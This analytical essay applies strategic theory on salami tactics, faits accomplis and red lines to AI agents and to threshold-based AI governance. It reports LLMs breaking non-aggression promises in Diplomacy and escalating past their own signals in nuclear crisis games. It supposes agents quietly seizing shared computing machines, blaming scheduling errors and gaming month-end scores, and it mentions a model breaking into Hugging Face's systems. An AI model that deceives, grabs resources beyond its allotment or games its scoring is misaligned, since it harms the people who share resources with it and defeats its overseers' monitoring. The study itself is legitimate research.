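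Slack (2018), in *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, argued that small forces deter a conventional war under two conditions. Nationalism in the defending country must be strong enough that an attack on its soldiers would force the government to respond, and the defender must be able to reinforce them with larger forces. Slack considers nationalism universal among modern states, so only the second condition varies. In his account, the British presence on Cyprus failed to stop Turkey in 1974 because Britain lacked the capacity to escalate. The second condition brings him closer to Reiter and Poast, since Stalin and Kim were counting on winning before American reinforcements arrived.

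Some statistical evidence supports putting troops on an ally's soil. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) found that, among American allies since the Second World War, deterrence failed more often as the share of American forces near an ally's territory grew, and less often as the share on its territory grew. Because the study measured shares of American forces, it doesn't show that a few hundred soldiers are enough.

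Most of this debate concerns invasions. Slack thinks a tripwire leaves a determined challenger free to use methods short of conventional war. French policy in Chad had this result. In 1983 France sent about 3,000 troops there and said it would resist any advance south of the 15th parallel by Libya or its rebel allies. Libyan forces stayed north of the line and kept much of the north. When the rebels raided south of the line in January 1984, France moved it one degree north, so Libya and the rebels lost some ground.

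A small garrison can do more against a landing on an otherwise empty island. A platoon there changes the local balance of forces, because the challenger can no longer take the island without a fight. Reiter and Poast argue for forces large enough to affect the outcome, and on such an island that may not take many people.

Altman thinks tripwires are often the best tool against faits accomplis, but warns that deploying one can be a provocation or even a fait accompli itself. He regards the absence of Japanese troops on the Senkakus, islands that Japan controls and China claims, as a serious vulnerability, but he also thinks that sending them would be risky and that Japan's opportunity to do so is gradually closing as China grows stronger. Another reason for caution is that an attacker may capture a garrison without killing anyone, as Argentina did in the Falklands.

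### Blocking a step, answering it or taking something in return

Denial means making the step physically difficult instead of threatening to punish it. It can be as simple as keeping a place occupied. Pakistan could take the posts above Kargil because they were empty, and Altman thinks China might take outposts in the Spratlys the same way if a storm forces their occupants to evacuate. He advises the occupants to return promptly.

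Denial can also begin after the challenger has started. In June 2017 Chinese crews began extending a road on the Doklam plateau, which both China and Bhutan claim. Indian soldiers crossed over and blocked them. The two sides shoved each other but didn't shoot. After about ten weeks both pulled back, and the road went no farther at that spot. FPRI's *Persistent Problems with the Gray Zone and an Old Way Forward* (2019) uses Doklam to show that the same conduct can be tolerable in one place and not in another. Whether it escalates depends mostly on how much the defender values the status quo and how well it can defend it.

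Denial spares the defender from having to decide on retaliation afterward. In Maass's account, it means the challenger must give up more to take the slice. But no government can guard every reef and ridge, and a challenger can go around the ones it does guard.

A defender that can't block every step has to decide how to answer those that succeed. *The Threshold Requirement in Asymmetric Conflicts* (Cohen and Bitton, 2015) explains why threatening war over each one tends to fail. The paper examines why strong states tolerate repeated small terrorist attacks sponsored by weaker states. One attack may not be worth a war, but preventing many later attacks could be. A state might reasonably accept a loss of 100 now to avoid losing 20 a year for the next ten years.

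If the weaker state attacks anyway, both governments would be better off returning to the earlier arrangement than fighting, and they will probably do so if they can talk to each other. The weaker state foresees this, so it isn't deterred. In the model, the strong state can sustain a strict threshold only if something prevents the two sides from renegotiating. Cohen and Bitton conclude that good international mediation could therefore lead to more state-sponsored terrorism. A threat of war over every meter of border has the same flaw, although their model isn't about territory.

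A threat of a small response is easier to believe because the defender loses little by carrying it out. The defender might tow away a buoy, turn back a patrol or suspend a trade permit. But the challenger may decide to accept a mild and predictable penalty. If it loses 1 each time it takes something worth 2, it will keep going. The response has to undo the gain or inflict a loss greater than the gain, and the challenger may answer with a small step of its own.

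The defender can also seize something in return. If China took the largest of the Senkakus, Altman suggests, Japan could occupy the smaller ones that were still vacant. China would then have to choose between accepting this and attacking. He contrasts this with Rex Tillerson's position. Before becoming secretary of state in 2017, Tillerson said the United States would tell China to stop building islands and would deny it access to them. Denying access would have required something like a blockade, which the United States never tried.

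A state can respond to a seizure with one of its own only if something comparable and undefended is within reach, and doing so doesn't recover what it lost. Japan already controls all of the Senkakus, so if it responded to a seizure there by occupying the smaller islands, it would only be protecting what it had left.

### Counting from a fixed baseline

A defender that compares each step with the situation just before it will find every step small. It can instead measure the total change from a fixed baseline. It can do this for anything countable, such as the number of soldiers in a border zone.

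In Illustration 1, a rule requires a response whenever the level rises by 10 percent or more. The level starts at 100, and the challenger raises it ten times, by 9 percent each time.

| Step | Level | Rise over previous level | Rise over original level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109.0 | 9% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 118.8 | 9% | 18.8% |
| 3 | 129.5 | 9% | 29.5% |
| 5 | 153.9 | 9% | 53.9% |
| 10 | 236.7 | 9% | 136.7% |

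If the rule compares each level with the previous one, no step requires a response, even though the level rises to about 2.37 times its starting value. If the rule compares each level with the original 100, the second step triggers it. The challenger can still take just under 10 percent without a response, but only once.

A defender might compromise by comparing each level with the level a year earlier. That catches small steps taken in quick succession, but a challenger can still raise the level by 9 percent a year and reach the same 2.37 times the starting level after ten years.

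A running total also helps when the defender can't measure small changes well, provided that it keeps the total in the right way.

In Illustration 2, each step adds 0.2 to the level, which is less than the standard error of 1 in any single measurement. The defender treats the total change as real only once it reaches twice the standard error of its estimate. The defender can estimate the total change by measuring the present level and comparing it with a known baseline, or by measuring each change separately and adding up the results.

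| Steps taken | True total change | Error when comparing with the baseline | Error when adding up separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 20 | 1 | 10 |

Suppose each step raises the level by 0.2 times the standard error of one measurement. Comparing the current level with the baseline involves only one uncertain measurement, so the total rise reaches two standard errors after 10 steps. Adding up separately measured changes brings in a new error each time. Independent errors partly cancel, so after *n* steps the combined error is √*n* times the error of one measurement. The total rise, 0.2*n*, equals twice the combined error only when *n* is 100, and by then the level has risen by 20 times the error of one measurement instead of 2.

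This assumes that the defender knows the baseline exactly. If it measured the baseline with the same error of 1, it would need 15 steps, which is still far fewer than 100. If it has good records of the level at each step, adding up the changes between consecutive levels gives the same answer as comparing the last level with the first. The defender has trouble when it has only separate reports of changes and no reliable record of the baseline.

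A defender should also expect some mistakes. After exactly 10 steps, random error is as likely to make the change look smaller as larger, so the measured change has only an even chance of exceeding 2. If the defender checks after every step, it will sometimes raise a false alarm.

In politics the harder problem is agreeing on the baseline. In Berlin in 1948, the Western powers and the Soviet Union could each point to an earlier state of affairs that the other had departed from. Circumstances also change for legitimate reasons, and the total change since a distant year will eventually exceed any limit, so the defender has to reset the baseline from time to time. If it does this openly, after deciding to accept the changes so far, it at least knows what it has accepted. Resetting automatically after every step means comparing each step only with the one before, which is the rule that missed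 all ten rises.

### When the defender doesn't want to act

A better line can help a defender notice a violation and prove it to others, but it can't make the defender willing to respond. In the first illustration, a defender with a fixed baseline learns at the second step that the level has risen by 18.8 percent in total. It still has to decide whether to start a dispute over the latest 9 percent, and if it can't reverse the first rise, knowing the total may not change its decision. As in the ten-slice example, what remains may no longer be worth a war, even if the defender knows exactly what it has lost.

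The Russia specialist Nigel Gould-Davies thinks "red line" is a bad metaphor because it suggests a fixed limit, while what states will accept can change radically and quickly. He cites Obama's warning to Syria as an example. Writing about Russia's warnings to the West, he objects to treating another government's declared limits as facts that everyone must respect. A defender that announces a limit should expect its opponents to be just as skeptical of it.

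RAND, the American research organization, notes that scholars have spent decades intensively studying how to deter armed conflict but have paid much less attention to deterring hostile acts below that level.

A defender that knows it will be reluctant to respond can prepare by choosing responses it would actually carry out. It can agree with its allies in advance to suspend a certain permit once the small steps reach a certain total, or let a local commander turn back patrols without asking the capital. But a government can usually cancel such arrangements when the time comes, and a challenger that expects it to do so has little reason to stop.

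## Would AI agents prefer small unilateral gains to open threats?

Nobody yet knows whether AI agents that work for different owners and want the same thing would tend to demand it under threat or simply take it. An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. Most agents today run on a large language model (LLM), which learns to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. Researchers have let LLMs threaten, fight and negotiate in simulated conflicts, but the games closest to this question mix those moves together.

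Suppose two companies share a computing cluster. Each is entitled to half, and each has an agent that schedules its jobs. If one agent wants more machines, it could demand another 5 percent of the cluster and threaten to withhold data that the other company needs. Or it could present the other agent with a fait accompli by starting jobs on the other company's idle machines. The other agent would then have to decide whether to cancel those jobs and begin a dispute. If the first agent took another 1 percent this way every week, it would be using salami tactics.

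Some explanations for why states seize things apply to AI agents better than others do. The arguments below that name no source extrapolate from the theory about states, and nobody has tested them on AI agents.

### Binding threats and open books

States often doubt each other's threats because carrying out a threat also hurts the state that made it. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing destructive conflict between advanced AI systems, Clifton (2020) expects AI to change how credible commitments work. These systems may be able to modify themselves, build successors and check parts of each other's inner workings. If the scheduling agent could show its rival that its code would withhold the data after a refusal, the rival would have little reason to suspect a bluff. Demands would then work more often, and the agent would have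 less reason to seize anything.

But the rival could commit first to refusing every demand. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Each driver has reason to throw out the steering wheel before the other does, and if both do, they crash. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also warns of such "commitment races." It adds that being able to commit generally strengthens an agent, although others can exploit an agent that has bound itself to cooperate.

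A commitment to refuse threats doesn't cover seizures. If a rival never gives in to demands, an agent could seize machines without demanding them first. The rival would need a separate commitment to respond to seizures. It would have to specify how many machines must be taken, for how long, and what evidence it needs before it responds, which raises all the same difficulties as drawing a red line.

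Better commitments could also make negotiation safer. In the valley example based on Tarar's model, the defender's promise not to reinforce would have been believable if the defender lost more than 9 points by breaking it, instead of 3. An AI defender might therefore put up a deposit worth more than 6 points and forfeit it automatically if it reinforced. This assumes that the deposit system works when the stakes are high. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that agents may face extreme pressure to defect in those situations, even if they are reliable from day to day.

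A defender that can inspect the challenger can tell a sincere threat from a bluff, which makes demands more effective. But if the challenger can inspect the defender, it learns how much the defender would tolerate losing. In the valley example, the challenger would know whether the defender would let 50 square miles go or only 42, and could take the larger amount whenever that was safe. This would prevent some wars but also make seizure more attractive.

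Clifton also describes a way to avoid fighting over something that can't be divided. If two countries trusted the same war simulator, they could award the territory by a random draw at the odds it gave and avoid the losses of a war. This would remove one cause of war but leave the advantage of moving first. In the valley example, a surprise landing doubles the challenger's chance of winning, so the challenger would do better to land first and propose the simulation afterward.

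### How a threatened agent would respond

A defender loses little by refusing a demand if the challenger threatens to take only what it is asking for. This holds whether the challenger wants an empty island or machines in a cluster, so this explanation is probably the one most likely to apply to AI agents. It assumes that the defending agent works out the consequences of refusing, but its designers may have already decided how it responds to demands.

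*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes a prompt that tells an agent never to give in to empty or silly threats, such as a protester's threat to stop watering his houseplants, and always to give in to highly effective ones. A rival that can make credible threats has little need to seize anything from an agent with those instructions.

One proposed defense against threats is for designers to give an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal of no real importance, so that a threatener would target it instead of something people value. Carrying out the threat would then do less harm. But a surrogate goal would not protect against a rival that takes the machines without threatening anyone.

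Some explanations for why states seize small gains depend on domestic politics, such as voters who might punish a leader for signing away a province, or officers looking for promotion. An AI agent has neither, but the way its developers score it could have a similar effect. If they reward it for the number of machines it holds at the end of the month, it gains by seizing some on the last day, even if the other company takes them back the next morning.

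An agent's approach also depends on what it wants. It can take idle machines, but it can't take a signed contract or another company's continued cooperation. Agents that mostly want things like these would have to bargain for them, even if they might prefer to act unilaterally.

These arguments all assume that the agent weighs gains and losses. Clifton cautions that AI systems may instead follow a messy collection of rules of thumb that no simple set of preferences describes. LLMs are also trained on a great deal of text about how governments behave in crises, and they may imitate that behavior when a prompt resembles a crisis.

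### Speed, cheap probes and constant monitoring

Software can act thousands of times a day, but in Fearon's model, acting more often only slightly increases how fast a challenger gains ground through salami tactics. In one version, the challenger gains 1 percent of the territory per period. If both sides acted a hundred times as often but discounted the future at the same rate per year, each slice would shrink to about 0.011 percent of the territory, and the hundred slices taken in the time of one original period would add up to about 1.1 percent.

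Speed helps the challenger far more when the defender is slow. If the other company's staff check the cluster once a week, an agent can take hundreds of small steps between checks, so the staff discover them all at once.

Probes would also take less effort with automation, and they may be easy to explain away. An agent that runs a job on the wrong machine can plausibly blame a scheduling error, because real ones are common. But a defender can also use software to log every job, compare the total with a fixed baseline and cancel whatever exceeds the limit, without anyone having to decide whether a few machines are worth a dispute.

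Maass's model gives a rough idea of how these changes would balance. If neither side expects anything to follow, the challenger gains from a slice and the defender doesn't retaliate when the slice's value is between *c* and *r*/*v*. Here *c* is the challenger's cost, *r* is the defender's cost of retaliating, and *v* is the chance that retaliation succeeds, which the table keeps at 0.6.

| | *c* | *r* | Slices that pay and go unpunished |
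|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1 | 10 | Worth between 1 and 16.7 |
| Both costs fall to a tenth | 0.1 | 1 | Worth between 0.1 and 1.67 |
| Only the defender's cost falls, to a twentieth | 1 | 0.5 | None |

If automation helps both sides equally, salami tactics still work, but with smaller slices. They stop being worthwhile only if retaliating becomes easy enough compared with taking a slice. This seems likely when the two sides are competing for machines in a cluster, because the defender can cancel a job as easily as the challenger can start it. It seems less likely for anything that is hard to return, such as a copied file.

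Automatic responses can penalize jobs by mistake. A system that checks the cluster every second makes 86,400 checks a day, so if one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, it will do so about nine times a day. Its owners would probably raise the limit to stop the complaints, and the rival could then use the extra room.

### Payne's nuclear crises

The most detailed evidence on how LLMs behave in a confrontation comes from a simulated nuclear crisis in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a dispute. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

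In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a signal and an action. The signal stated what the model intended to do, but the action didn't have to match it. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's choice first.

The models chose from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven were nonnuclear steps, from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, and ten involved threatening, displaying or using nuclear weapons. Each action had a number that determined its effect, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

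At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and tactical nuclear strikes occurred in 95 percent of games. No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which the models did 45 times, about 7 percent of their choices.

The threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes announcements and deployments as well as strikes. The rate was lower after actual nuclear use, although Payne gives it as 18 percent in the main text and 14 percent (4 of 28) in an appendix. Opponents de-escalated after 77 (27 percent) of the models' 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that."

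These percentages don't show that threats backfired. After the remaining 73 percent of explicit threats, opponents either escalated or stayed at the same level. Payne also doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened, so the threats might have had a small useful effect or none. And GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, so the figure mostly describes one model that often failed to follow through.

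Claude's action matched its signal 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, but it went further than it had signaled in 70 percent of its actions when the stakes were moderate and 60 percent when they were highest. Payne reads this as deliberate trust-building. Hiding a move preserves surprise, which is one of Altman's reasons for seizing without warning. But a model using salami tactics should hide its small steps most, and Claude usually signaled those accurately.

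Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every deadline game. The deadline games also had different storylines, including one in which whoever held more territory on turn 15 would win everything, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Still, the result makes sense, because small gains need time to add up and are no use to an agent that is behind on the last turn.

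### What the rules of the game rewarded

According to an appendix, the side that chose the more escalatory option each turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two options' hidden values. Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward had a value of 175 and a full-scale conventional assault had a value of 80, so a country could gain territory from an invading army by moving its nuclear weapons forward.

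In the simulation, a threat took territory directly, whether or not the opponent gave in, so the models never had to choose between threatening and seizing. Their constant threats count against the idea that LLMs simply prefer quiet gains. But the rules rewarded threats, so they are weak evidence of what the models would do if a threat could fail. Payne did reduce the effect of the gravest threats until someone had used a nuclear weapon.

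The same rule may help explain why no model made a concession. A side that conceded while its opponent escalated would widen the gap and lose more ground. In one scenario, the leaders were also told that backing down would cause their allies to defect. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Either is possible, but the instructions and scoring already gave the models good reasons not to concede.

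The models usually escalated through the intermediate options, though GPT-5.2 and Gemini sometimes made large jumps under a deadline. This gradual escalation looks only a little like salami tactics, because each step was more violent than the last and more likely to provoke a response. The gains also weren't secure, since the lead changed hands in 17 of the 21 games.

One of the 30 options was "Limited Military Probing," which meant border incursions and reconnaissance flights. Payne doesn't report how often the models chose it. The full results are public, so somebody could count, but the count would be hard to interpret because a probe lost ground whenever the opponent answered with anything stronger, and the opponent always saw the probe by the next turn.

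It is also unclear whether a model could make a proper ultimatum. One passage describes the signals as a way to communicate within a turn, but according to another, opponents saw them only on the next turn. If the second is right, a model that announced a demand and acted in the same turn gave its opponent no chance to comply.

The simulation sometimes replaced a model's nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one and told only that model that this was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that one was unintended. In the examples Payne quotes, opponents attributed the escalation to the other side's character. Denying intent by blaming an accident may therefore work badly against an AI defender, but none of these models tried it.

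### Threatening force and using it

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) separated threats from the use of force. The researchers asked eight LLMs to advise a real country in 151 written scenarios. They varied the country and some of the wording, and gave each version to every model five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike. The table gives each model's choices as a percentage of its valid answers. The last two columns add the nuclear options to the conventional ones.

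| Model | Conventional threat | Conventional force | All threats | All uses of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28 | 17 | 38 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27 | 15 | 46 | 16 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 15 | 21 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10 | 19 | 21 | 21 |
| GLM-4.7 | 28 | 16 | 50 | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29 | 19 | 44 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25 | 26 | 34 | 26 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21 | 18 | 36 | 19 |

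Five models recommended threatening conventional force more often than using it, and three did the reverse. With nuclear options included, six models recommended threats clearly more often than force, while ERNIE and Gemini recommended the two about equally often.

However, this differs from the choice between demanding something and seizing it. In the escalation example that Jensen and colleagues give in full, an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal in an ongoing war. The conventional threat is meant to deter further strikes, and the conventional use of force is a new offensive. Neither option is a small gain that the enemy might let pass.

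The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Nuclear options made up 31 percent of the recommendations to North Korea and 10 percent of those to the United States. A model whose advice changes this much with the name of the country may not have a general preference between threatening and acting.

### Board games and resource games

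The board game Diplomacy, set in Europe before the First World War, comes closer to the choice between bargaining for territory and taking it. Seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their orders at the same time, and their promises aren't binding. They gain strength by capturing cities and regions called supply centers. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets ordinary LLMs play the full game.

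Some models were quite passive unless the prompt encouraged aggression. Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay where they were 59 percent of the time. That fell to 24 percent after the researchers rewrote the prompt to demand aggression, telling the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards." With the same prompt, another small model, Devstral-Small, captured nearly twice as many supply centers as before and won nine games out of ten instead of three. How aggressively a model pursues territory can thus depend heavily on how its owner words the instructions.

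Duffy and colleagues also used an LLM to judge whether four models had kept their promises. The models broke between 19 and 49 percent of their promises not to attack and between 10 and 30 percent of their promises to stay neutral, though agreement among the judges was only moderate. A broken promise not to attack may be the closest thing in these experiments to a fait accompli, but the study doesn't report how much the attackers took or whether the victims let them keep it.

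One comparison suggests that AI agents might seize less territory when they can talk to each other. When players couldn't communicate, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, a Chinese model. When they could negotiate, its lead fell to 0.65 points, too little to distinguish from chance. This is consistent with Duffy and colleagues' earlier suspicion that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies, but it could also mean that Kimi-K2 simply gained more from negotiating.

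*Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that learned to gain ground gradually. It trained by playing against itself at Generals.io, an online game in which players spread across a grid and hunt for the enemy's base. It became good at "snowballing", which means turning a small lead into a larger one, partly by capturing enemy land just before the game handed out new troops for land held. As in Fearon's model, each gain made the next one easier. But the players were already at war, so the agent could not threaten to start one, and its opponent could not keep the peace by accepting a loss. The result shows that an agent can learn to make small gains skillfully, but not that it would choose them over demands.

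Most other crisis simulations don't measure whether AI agents prefer small unilateral gains to open threats. A 2024 study scored how far LLMs escalated in conflicts between invented nations, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted that study's design to examine legal risk, moral harm and regional bias.

### An experiment that would separate the two

A better test could use the valley example almost unchanged. Two agents would share 100 units, and one of them, the challenger, could do nothing, ask for some of the other's units, demand them under threat or take them. A threat would gain nothing unless the defender handed the units over. If the challenger took units instead, it would hold them while the defender decided whether to accept the loss or fight to reverse it.

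On these numbers, a challenger that weighs gains and losses would seize if the defender can reinforce after a demand, and negotiate if the defender can make a binding promise not to. A challenger that kept seizing even when the defender could make that promise would have a real preference for seizure, while one that kept making demands when seizing would gain it more would have a preference for demands.

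The researchers could then change one condition at a time:

- Let the challenger bind itself to carry out a threat. If seizures become rarer, doubts about credibility were one reason for them.
- Prevent the defender from reinforcing. If seizures become rarer, the challenger was relying on surprise.
- Hide how much the defender will tolerate. If the challenger switches from one large seizure to several small ones, it is using small steps to limit its risk.
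- Add real accidents that look like small seizures, and let the challenger claim them as an excuse.
- Give the defender an automatic response, with and without false alarms.

A game that tests for salami tactics would have to continue after the first gain, in some versions without a known final turn. The researchers should record the size of each step, whether the defender had left the previous one unanswered, and who held the units twenty rounds later, since a count of attacks and threats would not include any of this.

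Half of the games should be about computing time or warehouse space and half about borders, with the same underlying numbers. If the agents threaten each other over borders but not over warehouse space, they are probably imitating accounts of states in their training data. Each version would need many runs because models are often inconsistent, and human players should face the same choices for comparison. The instructions should also vary, because an agent told to hold as many machines as possible by Friday may behave quite differently from one told to keep on good terms with the company next door.

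## How AI rules based on thresholds would fare against small steps

Governments and AI companies have written rules that take effect when an AI model reaches a threshold, such as a certain amount of computation used in training or a dangerous skill. Like a red line between states, such a rule requires someone to measure something, compare it with a baseline, decide whether it has crossed the line, and respond.

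A company might deliberately keep each step too small to trigger a duty, which would be close to salami tactics, with the regulator as the defender. But AI models also improve gradually when nobody is trying to avoid a rule, and sometimes those who set a limit raise it as models approach it. Penalties may deter deliberate slicing, but they do nothing about a company that loosens its own policy or about ordinary progress, which calls for a better measure. The cases below include plenty of gradual progress and revised limits, but no clear example of deliberate slicing.

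### Counting computation

The simplest rules are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, both use this measure.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| What counts | All training, including later fine-tuning | Original training plus the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
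| Main duties | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Publish a report at release and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Since January 2026 |
| Who can change the figure | European Commission | State legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |

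Neither law forbids a company from crossing the threshold. In Europe, a company that crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is not especially risky. Because the consequences are modest, the threat to impose them is credible.

Both laws also use a fixed baseline. They add up computation from the start of training, so a model that grows through many small additions still reaches the threshold. But computation is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and developers keep getting more out of the same amount. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, which would put it below California's threshold even if no one had tried to avoid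 the law.

Improvements made after the main training run can make a model more capable while adding little to its training computation. Davidson and colleagues, in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), found that most of the techniques they surveyed helped as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Some helped more than a twentyfold increase, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the original training cost.

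Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example from OpenAI's data. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. A rule based on pretraining loss would have treated the two models the same. Lorica reports that Anthropic has objected to limits on pretraining alone, partly because they would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

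A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. They also considered a threshold set relative to the largest training run to date, which would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. That would be easier to administer, but the threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, so a model covered this year could be exempt in three years despite being just as dangerous.

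Sara Hooker concludes in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for compute thresholds to work well. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler accept that computation is a crude measure but defend it as a first filter. A developer can estimate how much computation a model will use before training begins, but can test for dangerous skills only once the model exists. Measuring computation also costs little, and an outsider can check the result.

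Heim and Koessler have the better argument for laws like these two, because a mistake in either direction does limited harm. If a harmless model is above the line, its developer has to do some extra paperwork. A dangerous model below it may escape the rules at first, but the European Commission can designate it anyway, and both thresholds can be changed. Their argument would be much weaker if crossing the line led to a ban. Rules that are easy to update can also be easy to repeal. A 2023 American executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

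### When the company is the judge

AI companies try to measure danger more directly in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The words "many" and "hardened" are open to interpretation, and OpenAI decides what they mean.

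The first model to reach this threshold was OpenAI's Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in the then unreleased model. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough for a release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026).

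Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release. Because of the threshold, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and strengthened its protections. But some of the delay had another cause, because OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after a different model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The 2025 framework had required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. OpenAI therefore wrote the standard at about the time it needed to meet it. Its judgment may well have been correct, but an outsider would have found it hard to tell whether the model passed because it was safe enough or because the standard was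 too low.

Outside assessors could make it easier to verify whether an AI developer has crossed a threshold. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI reports bringing in four organizations to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI still decides what happens if a threshold is crossed.

### Slow progress and sudden jumps

The opposite worry is that a model will pass a threshold in one jump. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

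Thresholds handle gradual progress more easily than sudden jumps, because every small improvement is another chance to measure. Suppose danger begins at 100 on some scale and a company starts preparing at 90. Models scoring 85, 91 and 96 would give it two warnings before the danger begins, but if the model after 85 scored 110, it would get none. Lowering the warning level to 80 would help with the jump, but the company would then spend longer working above that level and might get used to it.

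Astra fits this worry to some extent. OpenAI had rated its previous model High and recognized the possible change of level only after a few days of testing a model that already existed. But it recognized this before release and acted on the possibility instead of waiting for proof. That is a sensible way to handle a sudden jump, because the company then has to show that a model is below the line. A test can also become too easy to measure further gains. Astra scored 100 percent on one established test of building attacks from known flaws, so the same test could not show how much better its successor was. OpenAI built a second test from more recently disclosed flaws, though its stated reason was that Astra might already have seen the older ones.

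AI self-improvement is harder to measure than hacking because its threshold concerns a rate of progress. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that one of OpenAI's Critical indicators requires progress to run at five times its earlier speed for several months. Seven months at that speed would equal almost three years of progress at the old rate, so the indicator would be met long after the acceleration began. The essay also criticizes OpenAI for not defining a "generational" improvement or specifying how many months "several" means.

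The same essay reports that Anthropic used a factor of two instead of five. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to the summary of METR's report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Whether this crosses a threshold of two depends on the baseline years, how much of the acceleration is due to AI, and whether to act on the middle of the range or its upper end. Nothing in particular happens at exactly two, so a company that wanted to wait for better evidence could always find a reason to do so.

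The essay proposes a limit on the level of capability instead of the rate of progress. OpenAI would halt once a model could complete half the time tasks that take a skilled person two months. An independent body would measure this. A level measured from zero doesn't become easier to reach as recent progress speeds up. But two months is as arbitrary as a factor of five, and a company near the limit will argue about which tasks to include.

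### Companies that revise their own limits

A company can also relax the threshold itself. OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the April 2025 revision, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI might release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. In September 2026 OpenAI released Astra, rated Critical for cybersecurity. These events are weak evidence of a steady retreat, because the 2023 rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while Astra's rating describes what the model could do without them. OpenAI also justified the release by citing its safeguards, not the exception for rivals.

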